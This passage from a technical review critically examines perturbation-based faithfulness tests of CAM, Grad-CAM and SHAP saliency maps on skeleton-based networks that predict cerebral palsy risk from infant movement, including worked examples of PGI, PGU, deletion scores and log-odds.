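The researchers therefore grouped the joints into segments and gave each segment one factor. For slowing, they took the largest minimum factor in the segment that does not exceed 1. For speeding up, they took the smallest maximum factor that is not below 1. Both rules pick the mildest available change. At every moment the edited segment then has a shape that it really had at some point in the recording. (The published algorithm does not cover a segment in which every minimum factor is above 1, as may happen when an infant already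 moves more slowly than the reference.)

The last step multiplies the segment's factor by 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 or 1 for slowing, and by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 for speeding up. For a segment with two joints, the most extreme settings work out as follows:

| | Slowing | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of the two joints | 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.5 and 1.2 |
| Segment factor | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Multiplier | 0.20 | 5 |
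| Speed relative to the recording | 0.16 | 6 |
| Recorded motion in the edited window | 0.8 seconds, stretched over 5 | 5 seconds, squeezed into 0.83 |

A multiplier of 1 can still change the window, and in this example it slows the segment to 0.8 times its recorded speed. The same multiplier can also change the data by different amounts for two infants, or for the two arms of one infant, because their segment factors differ.

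The software changes a joint's velocity by reading its recorded trajectory at new times. If p(t) is the recorded position at time t and s is the relative speed, the edited position at time t is p(s × t). For example, if a joint is recorded at 10 and then 12 in successive frames, slowing it to half speed gives 10, 11 and 12, where 11 is interpolated.

Strong slowing removes some of the original positions, although Pellano and colleagues describe velocity scaling as keeping them and changing only the timing of the transitions between them. At 0.16 times the recorded speed, only 0.8 seconds of the original motion fits in the window, presumably the first 0.8. For example, a wrist that swings 10 units to either side of its starting point, completing a cycle every two seconds, covers a range of 20 units over the full window at its recorded speed. In the first 0.8 seconds, it goes out to one side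 and part of the way back, covering a range of 10. Slowing therefore halves the range and removes the later motion. If the predicted risk rises, the cause could be the lower speed, the smaller range or the missing motion.

Speeding up creates the opposite problem. At six times the recorded speed, the motion runs out after 0.83 seconds, leaving 4.17 seconds to fill. Neither Pellano and colleagues nor the description of their code, DeepInMotion's *XAI Perturbation Analysis Tool*, explains what fills them. The researchers do name the interpolation function, interp1d from the SciPy library. According to SciPy's *Extrapolation tips and tricks*, this function by default stops with an error if a program requests a time outside the recording, so the researchers must have chosen some way around it.

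If the software holds the last position once the sped-up motion ends, the arm moves very fast for less than a second and then freezes. It still travels the same distance in five seconds, so its average speed over the window doesn't change. If the software repeats the motion, the arm may jump each time the sequence restarts. Extending the trajectory in a straight line could carry the arm away from the body. Using the next part of the video would keep the arm moving fast throughout, but it would add up to 25 seconds of movement that the original window did not contain. This is less likely, since the code's input files appear to hold only pre-selected windows. The missing detail affects the study's most striking result, because speeding up the limbs in high-risk windows produced the largest changes in predicted risk.

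### Changing the angles

The angle test changes how far a limb turns. For each joint, the software measures the angle from the horizontal of the line connecting the joint's parent to it. The parent is the neighbouring joint it is attached to, such as the elbow for a wrist. The software multiplies Δ, the change in this angle from one frame to the next, by a factor and places the joint in the resulting direction, at its original distance from the parent. The factors come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of Δ, with the same ten multipliers as before. Only the head moves as a rigid segment in this test, because the other joints have more freedom to turn independently.

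Suppose a forearm 10 units long points at 30°, 40° and 55° in three successive frames. The two values of Δ are 10° and 15°. With a minimum factor of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.5, the software scales them by 0.4, to 4° and 6°, so the forearm now points at 30°, 34° and 40°. In the last frame, the wrist was originally 5.7 units across and 8.2 up from the elbow, and is now 7.7 across and 6.4 up. The forearm is 10 units long in both cases.

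This example assumes that each new direction is calculated from the edited one before it, which fits the researchers' description of the test as expanding or contracting a joint's range of positions. Under that assumption, the factor multiplies the limb's whole swing from its starting direction, so a factor of 6 turns a 30° swing into a 180° one. The bone keeps its length, but the published algorithm doesn't limit how far an elbow can bend.

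The algorithm may also produce false jumps, because it computes directions with a function whose output runs from −180° to 180°. A limb that turns from 179° to −179° has moved by only 2°, but subtracting the first angle from the second gives −358°. This is harmless before scaling, since rotations of −358° and 2° end in the same place. But multiplying −358° by 0.5 gives −179°, which is almost half a turn. Programmers usually correct for this before scaling. The published algorithm has no such step, though the researchers' code may include one.

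Although Pellano and colleagues present velocity and angle as separate properties, both edits change the speed of a limb. Consider a forearm that swings back and forth through 60° once a second:

| Edit | Range | Time for one cycle | Average turning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60° | 1 second | 120° per second |
| Speed × 0.5 | 60° | 2 seconds | 60° per second |
| Angle changes × 0.5 | 30° | 1 second | 60° per second |

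A network that responded only to average turning speed would react equally to both edits. If a network reacts differently to them, the rhythm or the range must matter too. This comparison requires the same scaling factor for both edits, but the study computed its factors for velocity and angle from different distributions.

The researchers also combined the two edits, changing the speed first and then the angles. They always paired slowing with smaller angles and speeding up with larger ones. In the example, halving both would reduce the average turning speed to 30° per second, a quarter of the original. A larger effect from the combined edit may therefore reflect only a larger change in turning speed. Pairing the edits the other way round would be more informative. Halving the speed and doubling the angle changes would keep the forearm's average turning speed at 120° per second, so any effect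 would have to come from its rhythm or range.

### How the edits spread

Pellano and colleagues changed the joint positions before the software computed the inputs, so both edits affect all three of the model's input branches. The position branch receives different positions, or the same ones at different times, and the velocity branch receives the new differences between them. The bone branch also changes, because Groos and colleagues define a bone as one joint's position minus its neighbour's, which captures the limb's direction as well as its length.

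The velocity test can therefore show that the model responds to slower or faster movement, but not that it relies on the velocity branch. To test the branch, the researchers could have multiplied only the velocity input by 0.5 and left the positions and bones unchanged. The drawback is that the velocities would then not match the positions, which could not happen in data from a video.

The edits also spread from one group of joints to the other, because selecting a single joint in the velocity test alters its entire segment. Suppose the shoulder, elbow and wrist form one segment, and only the shoulder is a top-k joint. Altering the top-k joints then changes the whole arm, and so does altering all the other joints, since they include the elbow and wrist. If the network responds strongly to that arm, both edits will have large effects and the map will seem uninformative, even if it ranked the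 shoulder correctly.

The angle test has a similar overlap along the chain of parent joints. Turning the upper arm moves the elbow, and the wrist must then move too to keep the forearm the same length. A tester could avoid most of this overlap by ranking whole segments from the start, or at least report which joints moved in each run.

The segment rule also does not preserve distances where segments meet. If an arm is slowed while the trunk moves at its recorded speed, the shoulder and neck positions come from different moments of the video, so the distance between them can change. The effect is probably small for an infant lying on its back, whose trunk moves relatively little.

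### Other ways to perturb a skeleton

A tester can also hide joints, shift them by a fixed distance or leave the input alone and change the network. These options differ in what they do to the three inputs:

| Perturbation | Positions | Velocities | Bones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the speed | New timing, and some positions may be lost | Scaled | New timing |
| Scaling the angles | New range | Changed | New directions, same lengths |
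| Masking with zeros | Fixed at one point | Zero | New directions and lengths |
| Constant offset | Shifted | Unchanged | Shifted |
| Changing edge weights in the network | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Masking is the simplest perturbation. *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition* illustrates masks that remove the left arm, a block of neighbouring joints, whole frames or a random selection of joints. That paper studies how to recognise actions from incomplete skeletons, but the same edits can test a saliency map.

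The network still needs coordinates for each masked joint. If the software enters zeros and the coordinates are centred on the pelvis, a masked wrist moves to the pelvis and stays there. With the elbow at (3, 4) and the wrist originally at (5, 6), the forearm grows from 2.8 units to 5. In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano and colleagues objected that masking can distort the skeletal structure on which such networks are trained, and so make the faithfulness results misleading. In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024) raised a related objection to an earlier test of Grad-CAM, in which masking had lowered the network's accuracy whether or not the masked joint was important.

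As an alternative, Tempel and colleagues changed the network. When a graph convolutional layer mixes a joint's features with those of its neighbours, a learned "edge weight" sets how much the joint's own features count. They reduced this weight to 0.00001 for selected joints in a cerebral palsy network with 29 joints. For a network that recognised everyday actions, they scaled the weights by a percentage instead.

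They chose the joints with SHAP instead of Grad-CAM. Reducing the weights of the ten joints that SHAP ranked highest for cerebral palsy lowered the network's sensitivity from 94.4% to 37.2%. Doing the same to ten random joints lowered it only to 61.2%, so the ranking clearly contained some information. But reducing the weights of just one random joint lowered sensitivity to 72.8%, so much of the drop comes from changing the weights at all.

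In their later comparison of SHAP and Grad-CAM, Tempel and colleagues used the same technique on cerebral palsy data. With Grad-CAM scores taken from a convolutional layer in the main part of the network, performance fell sharply once they altered more than about four of the highest-ranked joints, and the ranking did better than a random one. This is some of the more direct evidence for Grad-CAM on this kind of model, although the network differs from the ensemble of Groos and colleagues. Tempel and colleagues warn that the technique may favour Grad-CAM, which also works with the network's internal values for each joint.

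Reducing an edge weight is also a weaker intervention than it seems. The researchers describe it as simulating a mask, but as they define the weights, only a joint's link to itself changes. Its links to its neighbours keep a weight of 1. In the earlier chain of hand, shoulder and head, with an input of 6 at the hand, the values after two layers are:

| | Hand | Shoulder | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
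| Original network | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Hand's own weight reduced to almost 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The hand's signal still reaches the head through the shoulder, so the head's value has not changed. A small drop in performance would therefore not show that the hand's movement is unimportant. The test mainly measures how much the network depends on the values it stores at a joint, which is fairly close to what Grad-CAM scores but further from what a clinician would want to know about the infant's movement.

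The constant offset is the mildest of these changes. In both of their 2024 studies, Pellano and colleagues drew a random direction for each joint and added the same displacement to its position in every frame. In the study of everyday actions, they started at 2.5 cm, which is within the motion sensor's usual error, and went up to 80 cm. In the cerebral palsy study, the displacement was 1% of the infant's height, small enough to leave the skeleton looking natural.

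It also leaves the speed of every joint as it was. Write pₜ for a joint's position in frame t and d for the displacement. The velocity after the shift is

(pₜ + d) − (pₜ₋₁ + d) = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

which is the velocity before the shift. A wrist recorded at 10, 12 and 15 moves by 2 and then 3. Shifted by 1, it is at 11, 13 and 16, and still moves by 2 and then 3. The network's velocity branch receives exactly the same numbers, so any change in the prediction must come through the positions and bones. If a network relied entirely on velocity, its prediction would not change whichever joints the tester shifted, and a perfectly faithful map would do no better than a random one.

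The cerebral palsy model may be an exception because its software divides all coordinates by a multiple of the infant's trunk length. If the tester shifts the chest or pelvis before this step, the measured trunk length can change, which slightly changes every velocity. But this rescales the whole body at once, so it gives no information about the speed of a particular joint.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the stability result that led Pellano and colleagues to recommend Grad-CAM for velocity-related signs. Their measure divides the change in the map by the change in the velocity input. If the velocity input did not change, they divided by the small constant that the formula includes to avoid division by zero. The measure would then show only how much each map changed when the joints shifted position.

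## Scoring the change in prediction against a random baseline

After altering the two groups of joints, the skeleton studies mostly score the changes in prediction with two averages, PGI and PGU, and compare them with the same averages for randomly assigned attribution scores.

### PGI and PGU

PGI, the "prediction gap on important features", is the average absolute change in the prediction when the tester alters the k highest-ranked features. PGU is the same average for the unimportant features, meaning all the others. *OpenXAI* (2022), a framework for comparing explanation methods, includes both as measures of faithfulness. If f(x) is the prediction for the original input and f(x′) the prediction for an altered one, then

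PGI(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| with the top k features altered

PGU(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| with all the other features altered

The average is taken over repeated random alterations, such as 50 shifts in different directions. A faithful map should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Since nobody knows the right k in advance, researchers often compute both scores for every k and report the area under each curve.

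Suppose a network reads four joints and predicts a risk of 0.80. Altering the wrist lowers the prediction by 0.40, altering the knee lowers it by 0.20, altering the hip does nothing, and altering the nose raises it by 0.10. The effects add up, and a map ranks the joints in that order (the numbers are invented):

| k | Top-k joints | Prediction, top k altered | PGI | Prediction, others altered | PGU |
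|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Wrist | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Wrist, knee | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Wrist, knee, hip | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | All | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the PGI curve from k = 1 to k = 4 is 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.65. The area for PGU is 0.25.

A score of 1.65 has to be compared with the scores of other rankings. The average over all 24 possible rankings of these joints is 1.00 for PGI and 0.65 for PGU. Random rankings score well above zero because altering almost any group of joints changes this prediction, and at k = 4 every ranking alters the whole body.

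Networks also differ in how much their predictions change under any alteration. In the cerebral palsy results below, random scores reach a PGI of 1.378 on one of the individual networks, while CAM reaches only 0.782 on the full ensemble. This does not make random scores the better explanation, because that network's predictions change more when joints are moved. A PGI is therefore only meaningful when compared with a random baseline for the same network and the same alteration.

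### Deletion, insertion and degradation

These scores come from earlier tests on images. In the mid-2010s, Samek and colleagues developed "pixel-flipping" into a general test of heatmaps. The test replaces parts of an image in order of relevance and averages the drop in the class score. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues paired this deletion test with an insertion test, which restores the most relevant pixels first.

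A deletion curve plots the prediction itself as the tester alters more and more of the top-ranked features. It should fall quickly, so a small area under it is good. An insertion curve starts from a fully altered input and should rise quickly as the tester restores the top-ranked features, so a large area is good. The third and fifth columns of the table above contain the two curves. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas are 0.338 for deletion and 0.763 for insertion.

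The degradation score is the area between two deletion curves, one that removes the most relevant features first and one that removes the least relevant first. In the example, removing the least relevant joints first gives predictions of 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30. These are the insertion curve's values in reverse order, because removing everything except the top two joints leaves the same input as restoring only those two. The degradation score is therefore 0.763 − 0.338 = 0.425. It always equals the insertion area minus the deletion area if the tester alters features the same way in both tests, but testers may use, say, grey pixels for one and a blurred image for the other.

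| Score | Better if | The map | Average random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI, area | Higher | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| PGU, area | Lower | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.338 | 0.550 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.763 | 0.550 |
| Degradation | Higher | 0.425 | 0 |

Random rankings have an average degradation score of zero for any network, because reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking. A single random ranking can still score well above or below zero, so the tester needs many of them to judge whether 0.425 is unusual.

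### What absolute changes hide

PGI and PGU ignore the direction of a change in the prediction. Suppose a map scores the nose highest as evidence for cerebral palsy. Altering the nose should then lower the predicted risk, but in the example it raises the risk from 0.80 to 0.90. PGI still counts the 0.10 in the map's favour, whereas a deletion curve would rise and worsen the map's score.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight such measures in a common form. The measure derived from pixel-flipping uses the signed drop in the score, while PGI and PGU use its absolute size. This choice can change which of two maps scores better. If the map in the example ranked the nose third and the hip last, its PGU would improve from 0.25 to 0.15, because the joint ranked last would now be one with no effect, but its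 deletion score would worsen from 0.338 to 0.363.

Taking absolute values before averaging also makes noise look like importance. If half of the random shifts of a joint raise the prediction by 0.05 and the other half lower it by 0.05, the average change is zero but the PGI is 0.05.

Probabilities also change little near 0 and 1, even when the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), change substantially. A fall in log-odds from 9 to 7 lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.9991, while a fall of the same size from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. A very confident network can therefore have a tiny PGI for every map, including a correct one.

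The size of the alteration matters for a similar reason. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a toy model that outputs 1 if its first feature is above zero and 0 otherwise, and ignores its second feature. Yet at the point (2, 2), PGI does not clearly favour the map that ranks the first feature higher, because the prediction changes only if the alteration pushes that feature below zero. With normally distributed noise, this happens about 3 times in 100,000 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 16 times in 100 if it is 2. The paper objects that choosing a suitable width for the noise requires knowing beforehand which explanation to expect. Testing several widths and reporting all of them partly avoids this problem, as in the first of the skeleton studies.

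### Everyday actions: random scores often did as well

In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano and colleagues ran the test on EfficientGCN-B4, a version of the action-recognition network discussed earlier, using NTU RGB+D 60, a public dataset of people performing 60 everyday actions. They used six of the constant offsets described earlier, from 2.5 to 80 cm, with 50 random perturbations per sample at each distance. They computed PGI and PGU for every k from 1 to 25.

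They first chose the action that the network recognised best, jumping up (275 of 276 test samples correct), and the one it recognised worst, writing (174 of 272). Since CAM and Grad-CAM rank the joints identically for this network, they share their scores. These are some of the areas that Pellano and colleagues reported in the preprint:

| Action and offset | PGI, maps | PGI, random | PGU, maps | PGU, random |
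|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, 2.5 cm | 2.080 | 2.190 | 1.507 | 1.831 |
| Writing, 40 cm | 10.859 | 12.232 | 7.826 | 9.155 |
| Writing, 80 cm | 15.059 | 14.989 | 10.787 | 13.253 |
| Jumping up, 2.5 cm | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Jumping up, 80 cm | 2.281 | 5.474 | 0.938 | 1.149 |

For writing, random scores had a higher PGI than the maps at every offset except 80 cm, although at the smaller offsets the difference was well within the margin of error. For jumping up, the maps and the random scores had about the same PGI up to 5 cm. Beyond that, random scores had a higher PGI, and at 80 cm it was more than twice as high.

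The results were better for two actions that the researchers added to the published version. For checking the time on a watch, the maps beat random scores on PGI by a small margin. For clapping, they did so at every offset except 80 cm. The maps also had better PGU than random scores for both actions.

Pellano and colleagues concluded that changes in the prediction are an unreliable way to judge explanations of this network, and put more trust in stability. This is convincing for the jumping up action at small offsets. An area of 0.002 over the 24 steps from k = 1 to k = 25 is an average change in probability of about 0.0001, so there was almost no change to measure. The conclusion is less convincing for the writing action, where the probability did change. The low PGI there may mean that the maps ranked the joints badly, and anyone who would have accepted a high PGI as evidence for the maps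 needs an independent reason to dismiss this result.

In their SHAP study, Tempel and colleagues argued instead that PGI and PGU followed the same trend for the maps as for random scores because shifting joints this way did not separate important joints from unimportant ones.

In the table, the maps' PGI and PGU were both below random for writing at 40 cm and jumping up at 80 cm, so perturbing random groups of joints changed the prediction more than perturbing the joints the maps ranked highest or lowest. This is odd because a map that only had the order wrong should have a low PGI and a high PGU.

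One possible explanation is that random groups disturb more of the input. In a chain of five joints connected by four bones, shifting the two joints at one end changes two bones, but shifting the second and fourth joints changes all four. CAM and Grad-CAM often give neighbouring joints similar scores because the network has already mixed their values, so groups based on these scores tend to be connected patches of the body. Groups based on random scores are spread across the body. If this is the cause, the usual baseline is unfairly strong for this kind of perturbation, and random groups of connected joints would be a better comparison. The published results do not include such a baseline.

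### The cerebral palsy ensemble

The second study applied the same test to the model of Groos and colleagues. For the 160 windows, Pellano and colleagues used offsets of 1% of the infant's height, which is 6 mm for an infant 60 cm long. The areas below, for the full ensemble and three of the ten individual networks, cover k from 1 to 19:

| | PGI, CAM | PGI, Grad-CAM | PGI, random | PGU, CAM | PGU, Grad-CAM | PGU, random |
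|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| Model 5 | 1.516 | 1.535 | 1.234 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 1.066 |
| Model 9 | 1.048 | 1.333 | 1.053 | 1.028 | 0.754 | 0.981 |
| Model 10 | 0.680 | 0.621 | 0.762 | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.588 |

For the ensemble, both maps beat random scores on both measures. The advantage was modest for the important joints, where PGI was about 12% higher than random. It was clearer for the unimportant joints, where PGU was 24% lower than random for CAM and 30% lower for Grad-CAM. The maps were therefore better at identifying joints the model didn't need than joints it relied on.

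The differences are very small in units of predicted risk. The areas must be sums over k itself, since several exceed 1. Dividing them by the 18 steps from k = 1 to k = 19 therefore gives the average change in prediction. Altering the top-ranked joints changed the predicted risk by about 0.043 on average, compared with 0.039 for random joints. Small changes are expected because the joints were shifted only slightly. The average also understates the maps' advantage at low k, because rankings become harder to tell apart as k approaches 19, where all of them alter every joint. Scores for k = 3 or k = 5 would be more informative than the total area.

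Pellano and colleagues report that the advantage over random is statistically significant, with p below 0.005 for both maps. But their p-values fit a test with about 6,000 degrees of freedom, about the number you get by counting every group size in every window as a separate case for each of the two methods compared (160 × 19 × 2 = 6,080). The 19 values from one window are not independent, because they come from the same infant in the same five seconds, and the joints altered at k = 8 include all those altered at k = 7.

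Counting each window once gives a weaker result. The paper describes the margins around its scores as standard deviations in one place and confidence intervals in another, but confidence intervals fit its test statistics better. If the margins are confidence intervals, CAM's advantage in PGI is 0.081 (95% interval about −0.11 to 0.27), which could be due to chance, and its advantage in PGU is 0.167 (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.33). Grad-CAM's results are similar, with a somewhat clearer advantage in PGU. A paired test, which compares the methods within each window, would be more sensitive and might well confirm the PGI advantage too, but it requires each window's scores.

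Results varied a lot across the ten networks. CAM beat random scores on PGI in eight of them, and Grad-CAM in nine. Both maps were clearly better than random in model 5, but in model 10 both were worse than random on PGI, and Grad-CAM was also worse on PGU. In model 9, Grad-CAM did well but CAM did no better than random. An average over the ensemble can therefore hide networks where a map is no better than random scores.

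The windows came only from infants whom the model had classified correctly. Pellano and colleagues say this is because the stability measures require the true label to match the predicted one, but their formulas instead require the prediction to stay the same after the perturbation. PGI and PGU require neither, since both depend only on the model's output.

The restriction excluded the six infants with cerebral palsy whom the model missed and the seven it wrongly flagged. The results therefore give no evidence about whether the maps are faithful when the model is wrong, which a clinician reviewing an error would particularly want to know. Also, 136 of the 160 windows came from infants without cerebral palsy, so the averages mostly describe how the model reaches a correct low-risk prediction.

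The summary of Pellano's doctoral thesis, *Opening the Black Box*, presents the two studies as steps towards the 2025 test of velocity and angle. It states more bluntly than the first paper that both methods performed worse than random scores on EfficientGCN-B4. It also says both methods were consistently better than random for cerebral palsy, which is true of the ensemble's averages but not of every network in it.

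The second study is therefore the main support for using the maps to choose joints in the 2025 test, but it did not test whether the maps reflect the model's use of velocity. Its offsets left velocity unchanged, so the favourable PGU shows only that the maps carry some information about which positions and bones matter to the model. Pellano and colleagues later found that velocity had the dominant influence on the predicted risk.

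### SHAP against Grad-CAM

A random baseline is easy to beat, so it also helps to compare a map with another serious method. Tempel and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share depends on how much it changes the output when added to different combinations of the others. They used three everyday actions from NTU RGB+D and the same 557 infants that Groos and colleagues had studied, and altered edge weights as described earlier. For the everyday actions, they multiplied the weights of the chosen joints by 0.35.

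On all three actions, altering the joints that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced accuracy more than altering those that SHAP ranked highest. SHAP did as well or better for the first few joints, but then its effect levelled off, after about six joints for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe. The researchers plotted the Grad-CAM results without listing the values. For SHAP, Tempel and colleagues had given the accuracies in their earlier study:

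| Action | Unaltered | 5 joints, SHAP | 5 joints, random | 10 joints, SHAP | 10 joints, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 97.1% | 56.0% | 74.4% | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading | 79.7% | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| Putting on a shoe | 84.5% | 40.0% | 56.8% | 41.6% | 28.3% |

Altering the five joints that SHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy more than altering five random joints for all three actions, but with ten joints, the random choice reduced it much more for two of the three. Whether both methods beat random perturbation, as the later paper states, therefore depends on how many joints are altered. For picking something up, altering ten random joints also did more damage than altering the ten that SHAP ranked lowest, which left accuracy at 73.4%. The jumping results showed the same unexpected pattern with a different perturbation and a different method of scoring joints.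 This suggests that altering scattered joints may be especially harmful to these networks, however important the individual joints are.

On the cerebral palsy data, the large drop in sensitivity described earlier came from altering the joints that SHAP ranked highest for cerebral palsy. The results for predictions of no cerebral palsy are less favourable. Altering the ten joints that SHAP ranked highest for that class lowered specificity from 87.3% to 75.3%, while altering random joints lowered it to 80.4%. But altering the top-ranked joints lowered sensitivity even more, by 30.9 percentage points, so these joints mattered more for recognising affected infants than unaffected ones.

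Tempel and colleagues label these drops PGI and PGU, but the drops are changes in the performance of a whole group rather than average changes in individual predictions. If the threshold were 0.50, a fall in predicted risk from 0.95 to 0.60 would not count, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would count in full. Their values therefore cannot be compared with those of Pellano and colleagues.

In the later comparison on the same data, Tempel and colleagues measured how well the network still separated the two classes. Performance declined steadily as they altered more of the joints SHAP ranked highest, without the sharp fall produced by Grad-CAM scores from the convolutional layer. The attention layer's scores had given erratic results, but they agreed with SHAP in ranking the two knees highest for one infant with cerebral palsy. For an infant without the condition, the convolutional layer's map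 agreed with SHAP on the top joints instead. Agreement between two methods on a single infant was therefore a poor guide to which map would do well in the perturbation test.

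## Reading the results of the velocity and angle tests

If a map is faithful, altering its top-k joints should change the predicted risk more than altering all the others. In the tests by Pellano and colleagues, CAM passed in the low-risk windows when the edit included speed. Grad-CAM did not clearly pass any test, and both maps failed badly in the high-risk windows.

### Results for each map and edit

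Before any edit, the median predicted risk was about 0.02 in the low-risk windows and 0.89 in the high-risk ones. The table shows the approximate medians after the edits. "Less" means slower movement, smaller angle changes or both, and "more" means faster movement, larger angle changes or both. Where an entry is in words, it follows Pellano and colleagues' description.

| Edit, map and windows | Top-k, less | Others, less | Top-k, more | Others, more | Verdict |
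|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, CAM, low-risk | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.02 | Smaller effect | Pass |
| Speed, Grad-CAM, low-risk | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Unclear |
| Speed, CAM, high-risk | Minimal effect | Above 0.92 | Minimal effect | 0.36 to 0.15 | Fail |
| Speed, Grad-CAM, high-risk | Little effect | 0.93 | Little effect | Below 0.20 | Fail |
| Angle, CAM, low-risk | 0.03 | 0.03–0.04 | Slightly lower | Small effect | Unclear |
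| Angle, Grad-CAM, low-risk | Change of 0.01–0.02 | Slightly larger effect | Change of 0.01–0.02 | Slightly larger effect | Unclear |
| Angle, CAM, high-risk | 0.89–0.90 | Above 0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | About 0.50 | Fail |
| Angle, Grad-CAM, high-risk | Minimal effect | 0.92 | Minimal effect | 0.68 to 0.52 | Fail |
| Both, CAM, low-risk | 0.20 | Smaller effect | Stays low | Smaller effect | Pass |
| Both, Grad-CAM, low-risk | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Small effect | Unclear |
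| Both, CAM, high-risk | About 0.89 | Up to 0.95 | About 0.89 | 0.17 to 0.14 | Fail |
| Both, Grad-CAM, high-risk | No dramatic shift | Above 0.91 | No dramatic shift | Below 0.20–0.30 in some windows | Fail |

In the low-risk windows, CAM's top-k joints were the arms and the right leg. Slowing them raised the median to 0.20, while slowing the rest of the body raised it only to 0.05. The top-k group contains at most nine of the 19 joints, even counting both shoulders and the right hip, so its larger effect did not come from altering more of the body. This difference in effect is the best result for either map. The second pass adds little because it uses the same joints in the same windows and reaches the same 0.20.

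Grad-CAM's top-k joints in these windows were the right leg and right hip. Slowing them raised the median to 0.09, while slowing all the other joints raised it to 0.12. Strictly speaking, this is a failure, but the first edit slowed about three joints and the second about 16, so "unclear" is a fairer verdict. The angle edits hardly changed the median in low-risk windows, whichever joints they altered.

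In the high-risk windows, both maps had highlighted joints in or near the head. Changing how these joints moved had almost no effect on the median, but speeding up the rest of the body lowered it from 0.89 to 0.36 or less.

CAM's pass also depends on a convention. In low-risk windows, the top-k joints are those with the lowest scores for cerebral palsy. If the researchers had kept the usual rule that a high score marks an important joint, CAM would have failed here too, because in both risk groups the joints with lower CAM scores had the larger effect on the predicted risk. The convention is defensible if the arms and right leg were actively keeping the risk low, which would explain why slowing them raised it. The researchers could confirm this by checking the signed scores.

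Three features of the study make these verdicts less certain. First, it reports medians and interquartile ranges, which can hide changes in individual windows. Suppose altering the head changes the predicted risks of three windows from 0.80, 0.89 and 0.95 to 0.95, 0.89 and 0.80. The median and the spread stay the same, although the average absolute change is 0.10. The "minimal effect" of the head could hide such changes. PGI would reveal them, and the researchers could compute it from results they already have, since DeepInMotion's scripts save the prediction for every altered window.

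The study also has no random baseline, so it cannot show whether CAM's good result in low-risk windows is better than that of nine randomly chosen joints. The 493 high-risk windows probably come from far fewer infants, because the model flagged only 22 of the 139 test infants and most windows with a very high predicted risk presumably belong to them. If a few of these infants moved unusually, they could shape the whole result.

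### The same changes in log-odds

Because probabilities compress changes near 0 and 1, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is a larger change for the network than a rise from 0.89 to 0.92. Converting the medians to log-odds largely undoes this:

| Windows and edit | Predicted risk | Change in risk | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, CAM top-k slowed | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.18 | +2.5 |
| Low-risk, CAM others slowed | 0.02 to 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.95 |
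| Low-risk, Grad-CAM top-k slowed | 0.02 to 0.09 | +0.07 | +1.6 |
| Low-risk, Grad-CAM others slowed | 0.02 to 0.12 | +0.10 | +1.9 |
| High-risk, CAM others slowed | 0.89 to 0.92 | +0.03 | +0.35 |
| High-risk, CAM others sped up | 0.89 to 0.36 | −0.53 | −2.7 |
| High-risk, CAM others sped up | 0.89 to 0.15 | −0.74 | −3.8 |
| High-risk, CAM others, larger angles | 0.89 to 0.50 | −0.39 | −2.1 |

For example, the log-odds of 0.02 are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9 and those of 0.20 are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.4, a difference of 2.5. Rounding matters at the low end, because a starting median reported as 0.02 could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, which would put the change between 2.8 and 2.3.

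Measuring the effects in log-odds instead of probability changes none of the verdicts, but it does change one of the study's comparisons. Pellano and colleagues conclude that the effects are generally much larger in high-risk windows. In probability, the high-risk fall from 0.89 to 0.36 is about three times the low-risk rise from 0.02 to 0.20, but in log-odds the two are almost equal. The high-risk effect is clearly larger only at its most extreme, −3.8 in log-odds, and that edit sped up 14 joints, whereas the low-risk edit slowed at most nine.

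The log-odds can also be used to check roughly whether the effects of slowing different joints add up. CAM and Grad-CAM each split the same 19 joints into two groups, but they split them differently. If the effects add, the two groups' effects should sum to the effect of slowing the whole body under either split. The totals are 2.5 + 0.95 = 3.45 for CAM and 1.6 + 1.9 = 3.5 for Grad-CAM. Given the rounding, this close match could be partly luck, but it suggests that adding log-odds is a reasonable approximation for slowing.

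On that assumption, we can compare each group's effect with its share of the joints. If all 19 joints had equal influence, three of them would account for about 0.55 of Grad-CAM's total of 3.5, enough to raise the risk from 0.02 to 0.034. The right leg and hip raised it to 0.09. Grad-CAM therefore seems to have identified joints with more influence than average, although the other joints together had a larger effect.

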